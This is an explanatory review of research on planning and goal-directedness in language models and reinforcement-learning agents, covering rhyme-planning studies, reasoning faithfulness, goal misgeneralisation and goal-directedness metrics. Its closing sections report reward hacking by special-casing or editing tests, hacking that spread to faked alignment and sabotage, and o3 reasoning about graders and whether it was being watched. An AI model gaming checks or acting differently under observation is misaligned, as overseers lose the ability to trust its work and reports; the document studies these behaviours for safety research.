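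Features for the planned noun affected the article. Removing them made "an" less likely in cases where the model had chosen the article correctly. Multiplying their activity by five made "an" much more likely in cases where it had chosen incorrectly, while amplifying random features didn't help. The intervention also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which had the beginnings of the mechanism but often activated too few of these features.

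The "accountant" feature seems to raise the probability of "an" through an intermediate step that selects the article, rather than only directly, as an association between two words would. When the researchers blocked the feature's influence on other features, its effect on "an" became much weaker.

That step is still much like a learned heuristic, except that it responds to a word the model expects instead of one already in the text. The baby in shard theory's example advances similarly when it starts acting on a prediction that juice will come into view. Hanna and Ameisen found no general planner used across the different tasks. They think models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with cases that are common and important for reducing loss.

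### Why the rhyming studies disagree

Rhyming requires the model to plan further ahead, and here Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning than Lindsey and colleagues had. They gave the Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines. The largest model produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, but it seemed to start most second lines with little planning for how they would end. Near the end of the line, features that detect its approaching end made the model retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line.

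The researchers suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and amplified those from another poem. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under steering, and had the model supply it while they steered it toward the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about as often with either line, so the words of the steered line had not made it easier to reach.

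Researchers found some backward planning in prose. In a few couplets, the models had activated features for a particular upcoming word, such as "night". When the researchers activated such features during short stories, the models often produced the word, and larger models more often built a phrase leading up to it, such as "in the night". But the result depended on how strongly the researchers activated the feature.

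In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that planning for rhymes is universal. They deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model supplied the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have made it more likely. When the researchers steered a model toward a different rhyme at the end of the first line, it wrote a second line that led up to the new rhyme. For instance, it followed "Soaring above" with "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing".

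Both papers include Qwen-3 models, so differences between models can't fully explain why the papers disagree. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model chose the last word, so a strong push toward the rhyme could have hidden a small contribution from the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues' test is easier to pass, because a line only has to favour its rhyme more than lines written for other rhymes do. They computed their steering signal from the average difference between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, so it may carry meaning as well as sound.

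*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test. A feature for a future word counted as evidence of planning only if suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one token on the way to the future word, and removed that word. Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed the test, and the features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word. The model did plan in some programming tasks. While writing a command to sort a list by its second column, it put in a comma because it was going to specify the column. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the column number, the model closed the bracket and left the column out.

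Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied where in the text a model stores the rhyme it is about to write. They tested 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes at the line break could read the coming rhyme more easily in larger models. They then replaced activations in the original poem with activations from the same place in a poem with a different rhyme, to see whether the model's rhyme would change.

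This had a clear effect at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B, where the new rhyme appeared up to 63 per cent of the time. In its early layers, changing the last word of the first line also changed the rhyme. Around layer 30, changing that word stopped working and changing the line break began to work, as if the information had moved. Five attention heads, the components that carry information between positions, accounted for most of the transfer. In the other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, changing the line break had almost no effect, and the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line.

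Size alone therefore doesn't determine where the information is. The researchers used only five pairs of prompts, so the estimates are rough, and the range for the 63 per cent figure is 48 to 78 per cent.

| Study | Models | Where changing the rhyme worked | Did the line prepare for the new ending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Yes, in selected examples |
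| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen-3 models | End of the first line | Not clearly |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Last word of the first line, and in some models the line break | Yes |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | Last word of the first line, and in Gemma-3-27B also the line break | Not tested |

The location matters because the last word of the first line is part of the prompt. If changing that word changes the rhyme, the model may have used it only when it reached the rhyme. The line break has no sound of its own, so the model must have computed any rhyme information there before it began the second line. That makes Haiku and Gemma-3-27B the stronger cases for planning ahead. But Ma and Rui didn't test whether that information shaped the words leading to the rhyme, which they would need to do to show backward planning.

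Jacopin (2026) first reported in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that two small models reproduced Haiku's result, then corrected the claim. The intervention worked at the last token before the rhyme but had no effect at the line break. This fits Nainani and colleagues' finding that Gemma-2-2B improvises.

### Plans written out in text

Models can also write their plans down. A model that works through a problem in text before answering can list possible approaches, try one, identify a mistake and go back. The steps it writes become part of its input for later tokens, so it can use them much as a person uses notes.

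Reinforcement learning has made such written reasoning longer and more common. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported this effect when it trained R1 on problems with checkable answers. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) describes the two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for following the required format. Nobody graded the reasoning, but the model began to check its work and reconsider its approach. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the "aha moment", when self-reflection develops spontaneously.

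The usual training method, GRPO, has the model attempt a problem several times and compares the reward for each attempt with the average. Suppose a model rechecks its work in one attempt in ten. It is right 40 per cent of the time when it rechecks and 20 per cent when it doesn't, or 22 per cent overall. If a correct answer earns 1 point, attempts with a recheck average 0.18 points above the overall mean and the others 0.02 below. Rechecking will therefore become more common, even though the trainers reward only the answer.

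The method makes the tokens of a successful attempt more likely, whether or not each one helped. Expressions such as "Wait" could therefore spread partly as a mannerism. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which suppressing such words shortened responses without reducing their accuracy.

### Does reinforcement learning create this behaviour or amplify it?

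In the invented example, the model rechecked its work in a tenth of its attempts before training. If it had never done so, training would have had nothing to strengthen. This is the main argument that reinforcement learning amplifies patterns the model learned from human text. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence from Gandhi and others that models already backtrack and verify before reinforcement learning, and from Venhoff and others that this training mainly teaches a model when to use these skills.

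Yue and others (2025) found that "base" models, which haven't had reinforcement training, catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when both get enough attempts. If a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99 per cent. Training that raises the chance per attempt to 60 per cent makes the model far more useful, but doesn't enable it to solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

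Zhang and colleagues tested which choices account for the improvement. They trained a base model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics and gave it 120 problems from a difficult competition before and after training. Training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 10 to 19.3 per cent. The model also wrote "Wait" more often, with the average rising from 0.3 to 5.7 times per response.

They then let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4 per cent of tokens and raised the success rate to 18.4 per cent, which recovered about nine tenths of the gain from training. The responses also became nearly as long as the trained model's, because each substitution changed what the base model wrote afterwards.

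Just forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised its success rate to 13.2 per cent. The base model must already have had a more effective way of working that it rarely began without the cue, which supports amplification. But most of the gain came from later choices. Simple rules for inserting "Wait" didn't reproduce that gain, and making the base model use its own first choice at the same places gave only 14.7 per cent. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to make particular choices at particular points, even if the base model could carry on from them.

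Reinforcement training also seems to have made the model less likely to find some solutions. With 256 attempts per problem, the combined system solved 67.5 per cent of problems, while the reinforcement-trained model solved 61.4 per cent.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends the opposite view, that reinforcement learning can create abilities by improving simpler skills and combining them. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success at each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the problem 12 per cent of the time, which is for practical purposes a new ability, even though the model already had the skills for each step.

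The dispute is partly about what counts as new. If a solution counts as already present whenever the base model has a nonzero probability of producing it, then almost every improvement from training is amplification. The evidence favours amplification for backtracking, since base models already backtrack. It is harder to rule out that training creates something new in the case of long solutions that combine many steps, because nobody can sample the base model enough times to show that it would have found them.

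Later training may also improve latent planning that a model can already do. Nainani and colleagues compared Gemma-2-2B with a version trained to follow instructions and found that the base model also planned in the programming tasks, but less effectively. Instruction training isn't the same as reinforcement learning on checkable problems, but it seems to have had a similar effect here.

### Does the written plan determine the answer?

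A model's explanation of how it got an answer can differ from the computation it used. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59. One pathway in the model estimated the sum while another computed the last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

Written reasoning can also follow from an answer the model has already chosen. Maar and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and others (2023), who nudged models toward wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning to justify those answers. Maar and colleagues interpret this as forward and backward planning, in which the model represents an answer early and writes steps that lead to it. The written reasoning would then be a product of a latent plan rather than the plan itself.

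Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much the answer depends on the text. They cut the model's reasoning off after each token, made it answer immediately and recorded p, the probability of the answer it had originally given. For reasoning of T tokens, the score is

(1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability after k tokens, p_T is the probability after all of them, and JS measures how far apart the two are. If the model is 90 per cent sure before it reasons and stays that way, the score is 0. If p stays at 10 per cent for the first four fifths of the text and then jumps to 90 per cent, the score is about 0.29, using natural logarithms.

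The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on 40 kinds of puzzle. The score fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model had largely settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. The score rose reliably only where training had improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks with low scores, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well as training it to reason first.

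In geometry problems, the model learned to write out intermediate results, such as the slopes of lines, and its answer depended on them. In tasks that required rearranging a grid of numbers, it learned shortcuts, and its written reasoning shrank to a vague outline. Practice on these tasks seems to have worked like distillation, teaching the model to get the answer without working through the steps.

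These models were small, and many of the puzzles didn't require written reasoning. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, changing a few words changed how often the model solved hard competition problems, so the text did affect its performance. But a model can depend on its text without following the plan stated in it.

Yu and colleagues found two ways to make a model's answers depend more on its reasoning. One was to train the model on a small set of good worked solutions before reinforcement learning. The other, which didn't lower accuracy, was to reward the model for reasoning that affected its answer and that another model could follow.

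## How can a test tell whether an AI agent pursues a goal?

To tell whether an AI agent pursues a goal, a test has to put it in conditions where learned heuristics and planning would lead to different actions. In familiar conditions, both can lead to the same actions, so watching the agent there isn't enough. Reading its plans isn't enough either, because a language model's answer doesn't always depend on the reasoning it writes out.

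Some researchers compare an agent's behaviour with the best way of pursuing a supposed goal. Others search its activations for the goal or for a plan, or calculate how much better they can predict its behaviour if they assume it has the goal.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In the best-known test, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end, but it generally ignored the coin.

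Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but seems to use them for something other than what its training rewarded. An agent that ran into the first enemy would instead have failed because its abilities hadn't transferred.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, the trained agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava, so its score isn't clear evidence of even a partial interest in coins.

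Nothing in the original training distinguished the coin from the end of the level. But Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin much more reliably when just 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

More recent work tries to give rare levels more weight in training. Suppose the coin is worth a reward of 10 and is at the end of all but one in 1,000 levels. An agent that always runs to the end misses the coin in that one level but still averages 9.99, so training that maximises average reward does little to correct it. But the agent's regret in that level, the difference between the best possible reward and its own, is 10. Training that minimises the largest regret would therefore focus on that level.

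*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent with nearly the highest average reward can still misgeneralise, whereas an agent that minimises the largest expected regret can't. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, but they didn't always find the ideal policy. They also require a training program that can generate the levels that matter.

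### A wrong goal or a simple rule?

Moving the coin showed that the agent wasn't pursuing coins, but it may not have been pursuing the end of the level either. An agent following a rule such as "run right, and jump if something is in the way" would behave the same way without predicting where running leads.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level. The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall, or for whatever the critic rated most highly, should have stopped there, but this one ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

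This is evidence against the agent being a planner that uses the critic's values, but it fits the rule "run right" very well. To tell whether the agent follows that rule or pursues the goal of reaching the end, an experimenter could build levels where the only route to the end starts by going left. An agent with only the rule would get stuck.

The same paper describes an agent that earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. This could mean that the agent had come to want keys for their own sake, as Mill's miser does money, or simply that the sight of a key triggered an approach. The second explanation would also explain why the agent occasionally spent the rest of the game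 trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. No sensible plan would lead it to do that.

Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to distinguish a goal from a rule. They compare how probable an agent's behaviour would be if the agent were optimising some reward with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed policy that optimises nothing. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to a goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for the path of a policy that got stuck. But they constructed these paths for the test, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. They didn't claim that the CoinRun agent had learned to optimise anything internally.

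Another of their agents learned to find cheese in the top right of a maze. Always moving up and right wouldn't have been enough, because mazes need detours. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the internals of one such network. Alex Turner, the co-author of shard theory, supervised the project. The network's training mazes always had the cheese within a five-by-five area in the top right corner.

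The researchers placed the cheese elsewhere in about 5,000 new mazes where the agent had to choose between the route to the cheese and the route to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. From three measures of distance, they could predict with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after they controlled for the number of steps. Straight-line distance should not affect a planner that counts steps, since cheese just behind a wall may be a long walk away. Seeing
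 cheese nearby seems to have activated the agent's pursuit of it, much as the sight of a pouch activates the baby's juice shard.

In a middle layer of the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

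The researchers could also redirect the agent by changing one of the layer's 32,768 activations. When they set the activation for a chosen location to a high value, the agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for locations far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese.

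A rule that always led to the corner couldn't explain these results. The network had an internal target that researchers could change without retraining its ability to solve mazes, as expected of a clean goal. But the target only partly controlled the agent and competed with its tendency to go to the corner, which is closer to Carlsmith's messy kind of goal. The experiments also examined the target rather than the route to it, so they don't show whether the network planned its path as the Sokoban network did.

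### Separating ability from effort

If an agent fails to reach a supposed goal, it may lack the ability or it may not be making full use of it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations by measuring how far a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

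A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. A random choice gives 15 centimetres on average, and the model measures blocks well enough to reach 17. If it reaches only 16, it scores 0.5. A model that could reach only 16 because it measures less accurately would score 1 for the same tower.

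In the actual task, the models had three to five blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but every measurement contained random error. To find out how large a model's estimation errors were, Everitt and colleagues gave it a separate task of estimating only one block's height. They then simulated 10,000 choices with errors of that size to see how tall a tower the model should have been able to build. Other tasks required models to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with distractions and random changes to the models' actions.

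In spring 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which newer models have since overtaken. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but moved on without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

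A model could be more able than others without being more goal-directed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out the arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something more general than skill at one puzzle.

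The method assumes that a model fully uses an ability when researchers test it separately. A model that underused the ability equally in the separate test and in the full task would look fully goal-directed. A low score may also mean that the model is pursuing something else, such as the short answers that later training often rewards.

A high score doesn't show that a model is planning, since it could do well on a familiar task with learned heuristics alone. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model can keep taking measurements because it is stuck repeating its own output, so we can't tell from the number of measurements whether it is persisting deliberately or out of habit.

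### Comparing behaviour with an internal map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, moved one square at a time through grids written as text. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floor to mazes. The model could always see the whole grid and reasoned in writing before each move.

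The researchers first changed the grids in ways that shouldn't matter to an agent pursuing the goal. They reflected or rotated a grid, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes affected the length of the shortest route, and none made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. So the model probably wasn't relying on a rule such as "go down and to the right", but it could still have been using a more flexible one, such as "move towards the goal unless there is a wall".

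Next, the researchers added keys. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves were towards it. In another grid, two routes were equally short, but one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67 per cent of runs, compared with about half for an agent with no preference.

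Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in its instructions didn't always override this association. The model could therefore use a key to reach its goal when it needed one, but the presence of a key also affected its behavior when it didn't. A test with only the locked door would have missed the second effect.

The researchers then trained probes on the model's activations to identify what each square contained. Before the model began to reason, the best probes identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. The resulting maps placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but recorded walls poorly.

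These maps offer another way to tell whether a model is unable to reach a goal or isn't pursuing it. If the model is mistaken about where the goal is, a wrong move may be right on its own map. On average, 58 per cent of the model's inefficient moves would have been efficient if the decoded map had been correct. Some of these matches must be luck, since two of the four directions often shorten the route. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. 87 per cent of moves were efficient on the real grid, compared with 82.5 per cent on the decoded map. The probes may have missed some of what the model knew.

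Another probe used the model's activations to predict its next ten moves all at once, so that later predictions couldn't rely on earlier ones. The probe got the next move right 66 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 42 per cent before. Activations from before the reasoning were better for predicting the next five moves together, but even then the probe got all five right only 7 per cent of the time. Random guessing would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time, but that is easy to beat because routes often continue in the same direction for several squares.

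Probes can find information that a model doesn't use, so Arghal and colleagues also tried changing the activations. This affected the model's moves only when they changed every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it output its move. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is much like giving it a different grid, so this doesn't identify a separate goal or plan. The evidence that internal plans control behaviour is much stronger for the Sokoban network. Bush and colleagues could redirect that agent by changing its activations for a few squares.

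### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random:

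MEG = max over β of E[Σ (ln π(action | situation, β) − ln(1/n))]

Here π is the probability of the agent's action under the assumed goal, and n is the number of possible actions. The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E is the average over its behaviour. β represents how reliably the agent pursues the goal. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β rises it chooses the best action more often. "Maximum entropy" means that the measure uses the most random behaviour that would achieve each level of success, to keep assumptions about the agent to a minimum.

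In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The model predicts that the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

Suppose the mouse actually goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives a probability of 0.8, so

MEG = 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

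A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects how closely behaviour is tied to the cheese, whether the mouse seeks it or avoids it.

The CoinRun agent shows why the conditions matter. In a simplified version, the agent chooses between left and right and always goes right. If the coin is always on the right, the agent scores 0.69 both for pursuing the coin and for pursuing the right-hand side. If the coin is on the left half the time, its score for the coin drops to 0, while its score for the right-hand side stays at 0.69. But an agent that follows the rule "go right" gets the same scores as one that has the goal of being on the right, so MEG can't distinguish a learned heuristic from a goal in these conditions.

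The test can't reliably distinguish a means from an end either. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the outcome. For example, if someone can get food only by earning money, her behaviour will be at least as good evidence that she wants money as that she wants food.

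The score also depends on which possible goals the researchers consider. If they count an agent's own actions as a possible goal, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. They suggest that interventions, or understanding a network's internal algorithm, might distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit the original conditions. Their experiments used a grid of 40 squares, and they warn that the calculation may be intractable for much larger problems.

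### Are goals only in the description?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. On this view, attempts to do so measure how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that goes to some cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may want it now or later. They also argue that a goal needn't be entirely inside the agent, because a mouse may be searching for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow. Different systems can also pursue the same goal with quite different internal mechanisms, so there is no common mechanism for a probe to detect.

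To support the last point, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. But this task is much harder than most probing tasks. Swapping two hidden units rearranges a network's weights without changing what it does, so the same solution can look very different in different networks. In the maze and Sokoban studies, researchers instead read the activations of a single network. When they changed those activations, behaviour often changed as they had predicted, which would be hard to explain if the targets and plans existed only in the researchers' description.

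Experiments can also answer some of the questions about detail. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had mostly learned to pursue the colour. Likewise, describing the CoinRun agent as heading for the wall would have led to a wrong prediction when the wall became permeable. Some descriptions therefore predict an agent's behaviour better than others, regardless of who is observing it.

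The objection is still right that no finite series of experiments will leave exactly one description of a goal, although each experiment rules some out. It makes little sense to ask how goal-directed an agent is without specifying the goal and the conditions. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

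They would rather observe how agents behave in realistic simulations, including ones with several agents, because each agent's choices then depend on the others' in ways that MEG doesn't capture. Researchers wouldn't have to define a goal before running a simulation. But to predict what an agent will do outside it, they would again need a hypothesis about the agent's goal or the rules it follows.

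### A devaluation test for language models

The CoinRun test changed where running right led but kept the reward for a coin the same. An outcome devaluation test would instead make the coin worthless and check whether the agent still went after it. Everitt and colleagues list devaluation among the tests psychologists use on people, but they didn't run one. No devaluation test of a language-model agent seems to have been published.

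A test might use an agent that places orders for a simulated shop. During training, command A brings blue parts worth 10 points and command B brings red parts worth 3, so the agent comes to prefer A. The experimenters then freeze its weights and let it read a notice that customers no longer want blue parts. The notice must not mention the commands, because an agent instructed to stop using A could follow the instruction without using any knowledge of what A does.

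The test would need several other precautions:

- The agent shouldn't see the results of its orders during the test. Even with frozen weights, a language model can learn from results that appear in its input.
- The experimenters should offer the agent blue and red parts directly, to check that it now prefers red. Otherwise, they might mistake a failed devaluation for a habit, as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspect happened in experiments on people.
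- Other copies of the agent should read that customers no longer want red parts, to check that bad news alone doesn't make the agent change its orders.
- A separate test should check that the agent can say which command brings which part. If it can't, its persistence may reflect ignorance.

A second version should swap what the commands do. The agent would read that A now brings red parts and B brings blue ones, while blue parts kept their value. This would distinguish planning from the cached predictions of a successor representation:

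| What controls the agent | Blue parts become worthless | The commands swap parts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned heuristic | keeps using A | keeps using A |
| Cached predictions | switches to B | keeps using A |
| Planning with a world model | switches to B | switches to B |

The experimenters could repeat both versions on copies of the agent saved at different points in training. Later copies should adjust less to the notices if long practice turns planning into habit in language models, as it does in rats, but more if training with reward produces planning instead.

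*Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language models, changed an agent's goal rather than the value of an outcome. Agents managed simulated investments, and in some runs the experimenters switched the agents' goal. At the end, they asked the agents what their goal was. In runs where the switch was the only pressure, agents that had drifted from their assigned goal almost always stated a mixture of goals, such as earning high profits while holding stocks with low emissions. Only GPT-4o mini named the competing goal alone. But an agent can state one goal and act on another, so a devaluation test would have to measure which parts the agent orders.

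## Can a reinforced shortcut become something a language model aims at?

Reward hacking means getting a high training or test score in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose a company rewards a language model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model can earn the reward by writing a correct program or by editing the tests. If it learns to edit the tests, it may have learned only another heuristic, but it might also come to aim at the high score that this shortcut produces.

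Reward hacking can involve very different amounts of planning. In the simplest case, a model repeats a trick in situations where it was rewarded before. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that always adds a line to skip difficult tests. A model could also learn to look for such tricks in general, and so find new ones in unfamiliar tasks. Or it could reason about its grader, the program or model that scores its work, and choose its actions to get a high score.

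### Learning to hack from honest answers

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) showed in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* that a model can learn to hack more even when every answer it trains on is honest. The usual explanation for reward hacking, that a faulty grader rewarded it during training, doesn't cover this case.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, short programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a test might require the minimum of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. The model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a hack. When they told the model to pass the tests even if that required a special case, it hacked 28 per cent of the time.

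The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and discarded the hacks, which left 146 honest solutions with the model's written reasoning. They trained one copy of the model on these solutions with the instruction still in the prompt, and another with it removed. On new problems of the same kind, the copy trained with the instruction hacked less than the original model, while the copy trained without it hacked more.

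The reasoning seems to have increased the hacking. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them. In the problem about the minimum, the model considered a workaround for the incorrect test before writing the correct function. Training on such texts without the instruction taught the model to think about the tests unprompted, which gave it more opportunities to hack them.

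This could outweigh the honest answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model considers special-casing in 10 per cent of problems and goes through with it half the time, so it hacks in 5 per cent. If training makes it consider special-casing in 40 per cent of problems but go through with it only a quarter of the time, it hacks in 10 per cent. But a model that already considers special-casing in 90 per cent of problems has little room to consider it more. If that figure stays the same and the model goes through with it a quarter of the time instead of half, its hacking falls from 45 per cent of problems to about 22 per cent.

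This may be why the same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1, which already hacked often. In every model tested, training without the instruction still led to more hacking than training with it. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* also reports that the honest data produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. A reader pointed out that this comparison is misleading because the ordinary training kept the instruction in the prompt and may have taught the model to hack only when told to.

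Turner sees the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Another reader thought the result showed only that training on written reasoning makes that reasoning more common. Training on the answers alone would help show how much the reasoning matters. The researchers agreed this would be a useful control but hadn't run it.

They also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. They tested the model on the same kind of problem it had trained on, so the experiment shows how a trick can become more common, but not how it might spread to other tasks.

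### When hacking spreads to other conduct

Anthropic studied that kind of spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used documents or instructions to tell a model about possible hacks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on some of the company's real programming tasks. The model learned to hack. It also started to cooperate with malicious users, fake good behaviour and attempt sabotage, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

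Standard safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in similar conversations, but the model still misbehaved in tasks where it acted more independently. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the hacks. Another remedy, inoculation prompting, presented hacking as acceptable during training. The model still learned to hack, but its other behaviour didn't deteriorate in the same way.

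Inoculation prompting does the opposite of what Azarbal and colleagues did. They removed an instruction that would have explained why the model was thinking about hacks, and the model came to think about hacks without the instruction. Anthropic's researchers added an explanation, so the model could learn to hack without also learning to defy its developers. However, Højmark and colleagues cite later work by Dubiński and others in which inoculation prompting could still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

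The sabotage earned the model nothing, so a desire for a high score doesn't explain it. The model may instead have learned something broader about itself, such as that it cheats and works against the people in charge. If so, reinforcing a shortcut can change a model's behavior far beyond the original task without making the score its goal.

### Models that reason about their graders

Other models do reason explicitly about scores. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined the reasoning model o3 during part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. By "metagaming" they mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. In one test, the instructions prohibited using code for intermediate calculations. The model considered using code anyway, but decided against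 it because someone might inspect the conversation. In another, it wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation".

Metagaming became more common as training continued, both in tests of ability and in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In alignment tests, the share of cases where the model wrote that it might be being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although it hadn't trained on such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming increased while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same.

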